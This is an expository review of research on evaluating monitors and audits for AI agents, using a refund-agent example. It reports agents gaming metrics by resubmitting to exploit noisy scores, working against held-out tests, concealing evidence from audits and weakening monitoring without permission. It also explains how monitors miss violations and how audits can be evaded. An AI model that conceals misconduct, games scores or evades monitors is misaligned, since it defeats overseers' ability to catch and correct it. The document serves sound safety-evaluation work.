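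Kohli studied classification, and errors in monitoring agents could overlap more or less than classification errors do. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) used a task much closer to the refund example. Twelve monitors, one for each combination of model and evidence source, checked payments to suppliers. The four models were small and came from different developers, and the three sources were the invoice, the company's record of the supplier and the supplier's web portal.

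Zanolini then tested the monitors with misleading material and measured how often each of the 66 possible pairs failed together. Joint failure correlated strongly with reading the same source (rank correlation 0.698) and hardly at all with belonging to the same model family (0.010). The design accounts for part of this result, because a false source could reach only the monitors that read it. But monitors from all four families accepted the false source, which the design didn't guarantee. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also approved fraudulent payments when, and only when, their own source contained false details.

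This suggests giving monitors different evidence as well as different models. Zanolini tested a rule that allowed a payment only if the monitors approving it had read at least two sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on counting votes blocked 7.4%, and each approved about 0.1% of frauds. The rule failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance, because in one condition the only monitors still approving correct payments all read the invoice. Adding a fixed program that compared each payment with the supplier record solved this for the conditions tested. Persuasive text can't change such a program's result, but a false record can.

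Two monitors of different types may complement each other better than two monitors that use different language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a monitor that uses no language model on the same real data, and found that they failed on different classes of agent failure. A company would need this kind of evidence before counting a second monitor as an independent check.

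### Audits of agents that can conceal

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to study what happens when an agent can alter the evidence against it. They prove what follows from the model's assumptions but don't measure how often real agents misbehave or how often audits catch them.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much to conceal. The company audits at random and sets the penalty, which can be a deduction from the score that the agent's training rewards. The agent knows the odds and chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. Put simply, misconduct doesn't pay if:

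audit probability × chance that an audit finds surviving evidence × penalty > net gain from misconduct

Suppose the net gain is 10 points, an audit would find evidence half the time, and the penalty is 2,000 points. Auditing slightly more than 1% of runs is then enough to make the expected penalty exceed the gain. A penalty of 20,000 points would reduce that rate to slightly more than 0.1%. But if the agent can always erase the evidence, the expected penalty is zero, and raising the penalty won't help.

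Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not know before it acts whether it will be audited, and the company must be able to set penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward. If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from misconduct, no combination of audits and penalties deters every type. The company then needs better evidence, fewer or harder ways to conceal misconduct, or a smaller gain from it. It could reduce the gain, for example, by giving the agent credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution.

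In the model, more frequent audits deter some agents but give those that still misbehave more reason to conceal it. The share of remaining violations that audits detect can therefore fall as auditing increases. If a shop doubles its audits and finds fewer bad refunds, its agents may be behaving better or concealing more. For the same reason, a miss rate measured under light auditing may not hold under heavy auditing.

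Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face incident and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. Two conditions failed, the one on penalty size because agents expected to lose at most the credit for their task, and the one on timing because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance.

Real agents may not meet the model's assumptions. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. Secrecy may also fail, because *Blindfold* (2026) points out that a random audit draw made during deployment can leak.

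### A record the agent cannot alter

Whether evidence survives depends largely on who writes the record and who can change it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) presents HarnessAudit, a test system that uses logs from the software surrounding the agents instead of the agents' self-reports. The software logs every tool call, resource use and message between components, and captures the state of the environment before and after the run. For the refund agent, the equivalent evidence would be the payment processor's ledger and the approval system's log, both stored where the agent can't write.

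Protecting a log from later changes doesn't make its contents true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each piece of evidence on a blockchain, so that an auditor can confirm that the record hasn't changed since a given time. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that a policy was followed. If the agent wrote a false approval, the fingerprint would show only that the approval hadn't been changed since it was recorded.

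*Auditable Agents* (2026) includes in the audit verdict the guarantee protecting the record, along with the action, its context, the policy result and the responsible component. Studies of monitors could similarly state who writes each field the monitor reads. If a monitor takes the refund amount from the bank but the approval from the agent's notes, the approval check is only as reliable as those notes.

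### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning comes only from the agent, so a monitor can't get the same evidence from an outside source. Yet the reasoning may be the best available sign of intent, for instance when an agent underperforms on purpose. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims about such reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can use the reasoning or the answer to detect it more accurately than a simple baseline does on held-out cases. They argue that evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other.

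The first experiment used models that looked for security faults in code. In one model, a pattern of internal activity was associated with finding a vulnerability. Suppressing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning is connected to the computation behind the answer.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. It matched the human grade for 42% of that model's analyses, while answering "correct" every time would have matched 53%. With only 59 cases, this doesn't establish that the jury is worse than that baseline, but it gives no sign that the jury is better. Across three models' analyses, the jury recognised only four of the 34 incorrect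 ones. In one case, all three jurors accepted a plausible explanation of a memory fault that couldn't occur. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), so the task wasn't impossible.

In the second experiment, the prompt included a line saying that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly judged whether this line had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases. But a rule based only on the final answer would also have been right in all 22, because the model gave the expert's answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every other case. The result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped. About 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but seven tests did not reveal a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the effect. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the faithfulness of the reasoning remains unverified,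 not that the reasoning is unfaithful.

They propose that researchers state which property they claim, what material they examined, and whether they tested or assumed each step from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. In their example, they accept using the GPT-5.4 monitor to flag swayed answers "on cases like these". That approval is narrow because the monitor had the correct answers, which an auditor of real work often lacks.

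Li and colleagues accept that stronger monitors may well do better than this jury, but they point out that a monitor can succeed by using the answer alone, even if the reasoning is unfaithful. They also note that once monitors surpass people, researchers can no longer certify them by their agreement with human labels. Researchers would then need to check outcomes, such as whether a reported security fault works when someone runs it. A simple way to measure what the reasoning contributes is to run the same monitor with and without it and compare miss rates at the same false alarm rate.

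### Measuring the overlap

A study needs at least two agents and two monitors to test whether a monitor misses a larger share of violations by agents from its own model family. The table gives invented miss rates for such a test.

| Monitor's model family | Misses on bad refunds by agent A | Misses on bad refunds by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as agent A | 12% | 6% |
| Same family as agent B | 7% | 11% |

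The first row alone could mean that agent A's violations are harder to detect. The full table makes this unlikely, because the other monitor misses a larger share of agent B's violations. The average miss rate is 11.5% for same-family pairs and 6.5% for different-family pairs, so sharing a family appears to raise the miss rate by about five percentage points. For a compiled monitor, the rows should represent the models that wrote the rules. The agents should produce new runs for the test, and the monitor should read them in the format the company will use.

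If the company plans to use two monitors together, the study should also report how often both miss the same violation, for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Suppose two monitors from different families each miss 40 of 400 bad refunds. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about four of the same refunds. If they both miss 18, the joint miss rate is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 7%, assuming the refunds are independent of one another. The study can then compare this rate with the rate for a same-family pair on the same 400 refunds.

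These rates are meaningful only if the record is sound. Before the test, someone should confirm that the agent lacks permission to change or delete the entries the monitor reads. Afterwards, staff should compare a random sample of entries with a source outside the agent's control, such as the bank's statement of which card received the money.

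## Whether a result holds outside the study that produced it

Suppose a study shows that the refund monitor has a sound contract, correct labels and low error rates, and that its mistakes rarely coincide with the agent's. The evidence still comes from one shop, a few agents and one period. The monitor may do worse at another shop, or at the same shop after it switches to a newer agent. Researchers can find out only by changing these conditions and testing again.

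### From a demonstration to an established finding

The table lists six kinds of test, roughly in order of how much they reveal about other settings.

| Test | What is new to the monitor | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | Nothing | Xiao and colleagues scored contracts on the attacks they had drawn them from. | 1.7% of attacks succeeded |
| Held-out cases | The cases | They also scored contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. | 5.3% of attacks succeeded |
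| New tasks | The tasks and tools | Storf and colleagues chose monitors on artificial records and tested them on agents running real code. | Scores of 0.853 and 0.866 |
| New agents | The agent's model | Xiao and colleagues replayed one set of contracts over runs of 23 models. | 55% to 100% of unsafe runs caught, depending on the model |
| Independent replication | The research team | Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests of AI auditors. | 98% of reward hacking caught by GPT-5 |
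| Deployment | Real users and real work | Zhang ran LLM judges on 8,600 real coding sessions. | Severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset |

A later test in this list doesn't replace an earlier one. Deployment is the most realistic setting, for example, but real sessions aren't labelled with the correct verdict. Zhang's 1.9% is the share of sessions in which the judges found an agent seriously weakening monitoring or review without permission. It doesn't measure how many such sessions the judges missed, so a company also needs labelled tests.

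Hall and Thompson's work is only a partial replication, because they used METR's transcripts and stayed close to its prompt. Even so, their 98% is well above the 87% that METR's best monitors reached at the same false alarm rate. Both teams used GPT-5 and the same dataset, so the gap probably comes from details such as the prompt's wording, how they set the threshold or which transcripts they included. Neither study alone would have shown that these details could matter so much.

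### ContrAgent with and without the attacks

ContrAgent's test on AgentDojo shows how much better a monitor can perform when it is written from the attacks used to test it. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which 22 models encountered instructions planted by an attacker. With no defence, 18.0% of the attacks succeeded. Contracts drawn from the recorded attacks cut this to 1.7%, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks let about three times as many succeed (5.3%), with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

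Xiao and colleagues call the 1.7% an "in-sample diagnostic", meaning the contracts and the score came from the same data. The figure suggests how well this kind of rule can do when its author knows exactly what to expect, so the remaining 1.7% points to limits in the rules or the record rather than in the author's foresight. It does not estimate how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack.

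The 5.3% is probably favourable too. These contracts blocked certain actions on targets outside the task's legitimate set, which Xiao and colleagues took partly from the benchmark's reference information for each task. A company has no such reference for a new customer request. It would have to work out the legitimate targets from the request itself, and any mistakes would add misses or false alarms. Repeating the test without the reference information would show how much it helped.

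The replay also can't show what happens after the monitor blocks an action. Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed, but a live agent might recover and finish the task, or try the harmful action again in another form. Their test on SOPBench did use live agents, but it measured compliance with procedures, so it doesn't show what happens after a blocked attack either.

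### Monitors chosen on artificial records

The change from development to testing was larger for Storf and colleagues' monitors. For half of the 2,000 artificial records used in development, a single model wrote the entire record, including the tool results, and another model judged how realistic it looked. For the other half, one model played the agent while another simulated its environment. The 7,500 test records came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro working in five environments, where their commands actually ran inside a sandbox.

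In the test set, a program rather than a language model labeled each run by checking whether the agent had completed a hidden harmful task. Storf and colleagues discarded about 49% of the runs in which the agent had been given such a task, because the agent had failed to complete it. This kept the labels clean, but it also removed failed attempts, which a company would want its monitor to catch.

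They began with a simple search, trying 15 prompts with each of three models and picking the combination that did best on each of two sets of artificial records. The two winners scored 0.853 and 0.866 out of 1 on the test set. This is good evidence that artificial examples can help people choose a monitor for more realistic work, at least when the hidden tasks are as blatant as these.

Storf and colleagues then tried heavier tuning. People revised the prompts in up to three rounds, guided by the monitor's errors, and optimisation programs also rewrote prompts. Tuning improved the test score when it started from a minimal prompt. When it started from the best of the 15 prompts, it generally brought no improvement, and some test scores fell. The one significant gain came from human revision on the records written by a single model. The researchers' reading of the prompts suggested that tuning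 had begun to exploit quirks of the artificial records.

One possible explanation is that the artificial records were too unlike the real ones. To test this, Storf and colleagues tuned another monitor on 1,000 separate records from the realistic environments. It scored 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83), so realistic data did not raise the performance ceiling. Their search on those records was limited, however, and a better method might raise it.

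Choosing the best of many candidates by test score inflates the winner's score, even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a shop has a language model write 50 refund monitors, each of which would catch 80% of bad refunds in the long run. If the shop tests each one on its own sample of 100 bad refunds, luck alone will typically give the best one a score of 88% or 89%. Its score will fall to about 80% on fresh bad refunds. The shop can use the first test to choose a monitor, but it needs a second test on fresh refunds to measure how good that monitor is.

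### Longer records and newer agents

The artificial records in Storf and colleagues' study had a median length of about 4,500 tokens in one half and about 21,800 in the other. When the researchers tested Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, they removed records longer than 24,000 tokens, which left about 6,700 of the 7,500. By contrast, many of the transcripts METR's investigators faced after the Hugging Face incident were millions of tokens long.

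Results are likely to be worse on longer records, because even the strongest judges in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments became less accurate on complex rules as the logs grew. A fixed program such as ContrAgent's has an advantage here, because its work on each event doesn't grow with the length of the record. A study of an LLM judge should report the miss rate separately for short and long records, and make no claim about records longer than those it tested.

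A new agent can change the result even if the monitor and the tasks stay the same. Xiao and colleagues argue that ContrAgent's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's model. This is true in that the same record always gets the same verdict. But in their replay, the share of unsafe runs that the contracts caught varied a great deal between agents.

| Agent's model | Unsafe runs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
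| GPT-4o | 322 | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 179 | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 420 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 54.7% |

In both pairs, the contracts caught a smaller share of the newer model's violations. The gap between the two Gemini models is far too large to be sampling error. The most likely cause is that the models break different rules, and the library covers only some of them. The share does not simply fall with newer models, since the contracts caught 92.9% of GPT-5-mini's 42 unsafe runs. Still, a company that had measured 81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash would have been badly wrong to expect the same rate after upgrading.

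Newer agents may also be harder for any monitor to check, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anyone reporting a monitor's results should therefore name the agents in the test and give a date.

### Supervision methods that models designed

A model-written monitor is one example of a supervision method designed by a language model. Anthropic has tested the broader idea with automated alignment researchers, which are agents that propose, run and refine experiments. In a study from April 2026, the agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

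performance gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, the performance gap recovered is 0.75. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

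In the setting where they were free to experiment, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, a real achievement compared with 0.23 for human researchers. On other data, the method recovered 0.94 for maths but 0.47 for coding, about half the original figure. Anthropic found no significant gain on a production model. Some agents also gamed the metric.

This work is relevant to monitors because it shows that models can design supervision that does well on a measurable target, and that this success may not carry over. It didn't test monitors, however, because the agents produced training methods, and the measure was how well a model answered questions, not how well it found misconduct in a trajectory.

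In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had such agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and the invention of unsupported claims. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held under Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios.

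When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their results did not generalise. Something similar may well be true of monitors. If so, a model that writes monitors should practise on cases from several independent sources.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes, a method could lower a benchmark score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each of those drops is within its margin of error, but all ten scores would be unlikely to fall if the methods had no effect. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse in general abilities but doesn't show that those abilities are unchanged.

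They also had a weaker model try to improve a stronger one, which is the arrangement that matters most for the future. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this same score, so the 65% is closer to an in-sample result than the small models' held-out scores are.

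The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model also confirmed which of them had cheated. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. No confirmed case became a reported method. The true number of cases could be higher, because the records were too long for the monitor to read at once and Opus 4.8, as the reviewer, may have shared the agents' view of what counts as cheating.

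### Why such research is hard to check

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In each, a group of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard and typically submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work in about 16 hours. After the first run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused. A closer look showed that one agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to benefit from noise in the score, and that another had skipped the public test and worked directly against the held-out test.

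The second run went best because the agents reached the maximum score almost at once and then made harder tests for themselves, which led them to a correct and useful result. In the third run, LLM judges scored a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve with new evidence. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, and they resubmitted it repeatedly. When the researcher told them to try something new, they made small edits and went back to resubmitting.

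Arcadia Impact repeated the second and third runs and saw much the same behaviour, even with a different model in the third. The same team ran these repeats, but Chen and colleagues had separately found that most of the cheating they confirmed consisted of reruns. Two teams have therefore observed agents exploiting a noisy score. Both teams used Claude agents that could see one another's results on a leaderboard, so the finding may not extend to agents that work alone.

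A monitor-writing agent that can submit many versions for scoring may keep the one that scored highest by luck, and its human supervisor may not notice this among hundreds of submissions. Arcadia Impact found that agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on, which makes a review at the end especially difficult.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such problems could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment even if no agent intends sabotage. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people systematically misjudge it. Errors can therefore survive review, and people can also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion. The argument applies least to a refund limit, which anyone can check, and much more to a claim that a monitor would catch a capable agent with hidden aims, where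 the test cases, the labels and the definition of success all depend on judgement.

### Fair baselines

A new monitor can also look good because researchers compared it with a weak baseline. In Storf and colleagues' experiment with Kimi K2.6, choosing the best of 15 prompts produced the whole gain of 0.19 over a minimal prompt. Human revision, automated optimisation and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, added no significant improvement. Researchers who compared a fine-tuned monitor only with the minimal prompt could have credited fine-tuning with a gain available from trying 15 prompts. The baseline should receive as much tuning as the new method, on the same data.

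Comparisons should also account for computation. A system that asks a model many narrow questions about each trajectory should be compared with an LLM judge that reads the trajectory several times and takes a vote. The new method can also be the one that needs less computing time. In the AgentDojo comparison on GPT-4o, 6.84% of attacks succeeded when a language model filtered the agent's tools, compared with 11.1% under ContrAgent contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. The agent completed 71.8% of its attack-free tasks under either defence, but the filter added about 500 milliseconds to each call, roughly 3,000 times as much as ContrAgent.

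Xiao and colleagues' table also highlights ContrAgent's in-sample figure of 0.79%, which doesn't belong in a ranking of defences. The rival defences' success rates come from AgentDojo's published results, while ContrAgent's come from replays, so running every defence live with the same agent would be a fairer comparison.

Comparing costs is a poor way to judge whether two sides had an equal chance. In Chen and colleagues' study, running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost at most $960 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault, whereas the human researchers supplied 30 ideas across seven faults and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, and that taking the best of so many attempts biases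 the agents' figure upwards.

Every evaluation of a monitor should compare it with a simple rule. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the GPT-5.4 monitor. For the refund monitor, the rule might flag any payment to a card other than the one used for the order. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 bad refunds and this rule catches 85 with no more false alarms, the argument for using the monitor depends on that difference of 10. Researchers should check which refunds only the monitor caught and which, if any, only the rule caught.

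### Evidence from inside a company

A company that relies on monitors makes a broader claim than any benchmark can support. monika_j and Hobbhahn divide this claim into six. The first three concern coverage, capability and trust, and each needs its own evidence.

Coverage means that monitors operate in every internal setting where agents run. The monitoring team's own list can't establish this, because any setting the team forgot will be missing from it. An evaluator could instead compare the monitor's logs with a separate source, such as records of computing use. If those records show 50,000 agent sessions in a week and the monitor read 47,000, coverage is 94%, and someone should find out what happened in the other 3,000, which may be harmless tests or may include sessions run by the agents with the most freedom.

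The capability claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which agents operate inside the company beyond its control. Waiting for a real case would be reckless, so evaluators have to stage cases without warning the people who review the monitors' flags. These tests should use current agents, realistic amounts of ordinary work and the company's normal threshold for flagging. In a related test, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) inserted known failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, into coding sessions and had 16 models score them for severity. This method tests monitors in realistic settings where the answers are known, but a deleted file is much easier to recognise than a rogue deployment.

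The claim that monitors can be trusted is about the monitors themselves, which developers often build from their own internal models. Evidence for it would include the comparison of same-family and different-family pairs described earlier, and tests of whether the monitor reports misconduct when it has a reason not to. Evaluators should also check who can change the monitor's prompt, threshold and logs, because Zhang found that agents sometimes weaken review without permission.

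The proposal also covers whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. A drill could provide evidence of this if evaluators record when the monitor flagged the staged event, when a person read the flag, and whom the company told. monika_j and Hobbhahn leave out containment, such as sandboxes and blocked actions. Good evidence for their claims would therefore show that a company notices trouble, without showing that it can stop it.

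Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which matters because a finding of no subversion means little unless readers know where the evaluators could look.

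Evaluators need independence as well as access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on the findings. Apollo Research evaluates AI companies and is also building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents (*AI Agent Monitoring*). This gives it useful expertise and a commercial interest in monitoring, so its reports should disclose any customers among the companies it evaluates.

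GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That schedule suits monitors better than a one-time certificate would, because agents and monitors may both change several times a year.

### What to freeze, test and repeat

Before the final test, researchers should freeze the monitor by recording its exact prompt or code, its threshold and the version of any model it uses. Chen and colleagues' system similarly required each agent to describe its method before seeing a result, and the evaluator would not score code that had changed since its approval. If the refund monitor's author corrects a rule after seeing a missed refund, the corrected version is a new monitor and needs a new test.

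The test cases should stay untouched until the final evaluation, ideally held by someone outside the team, because they lose their value as soon as anyone uses them to make a choice. Chen and colleagues handled this well in their experiments on small models. They used the held-out benchmark to choose which method to examine further, so for that method they counted the benchmark as part of the selection and used Petri as the test.

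An outside team should then repeat the study with its own cases and agents, after stating what result would count against the claim. Suppose the first shop's monitor missed 12 of 400 bad refunds (3%), and its developers claim a miss rate below 5%. A second shop tests the same monitor, unchanged, on 400 of its own bad refunds. The monitor misses 44 (11%), so the claim fails there. Of those misses, 32 involve store credit, which the first shop doesn't offer and which makes up 100 of the second shop's cases. The other 300 cases are card refunds, and the monitor missed 12 of them (4%).

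The developers could now limit their claim to card refunds. But they would have chosen that limit after seeing the results, so the 4% is an in-sample figure and needs confirmation at a third retailer. If it holds there, they can state a range of validity: card refunds, two named agent models, records of up to 20,000 tokens, tests completed in November 2026. A shop that adds store credit, changes its agent or starts producing longer records is outside that range and should retest the monitor before relying on it.
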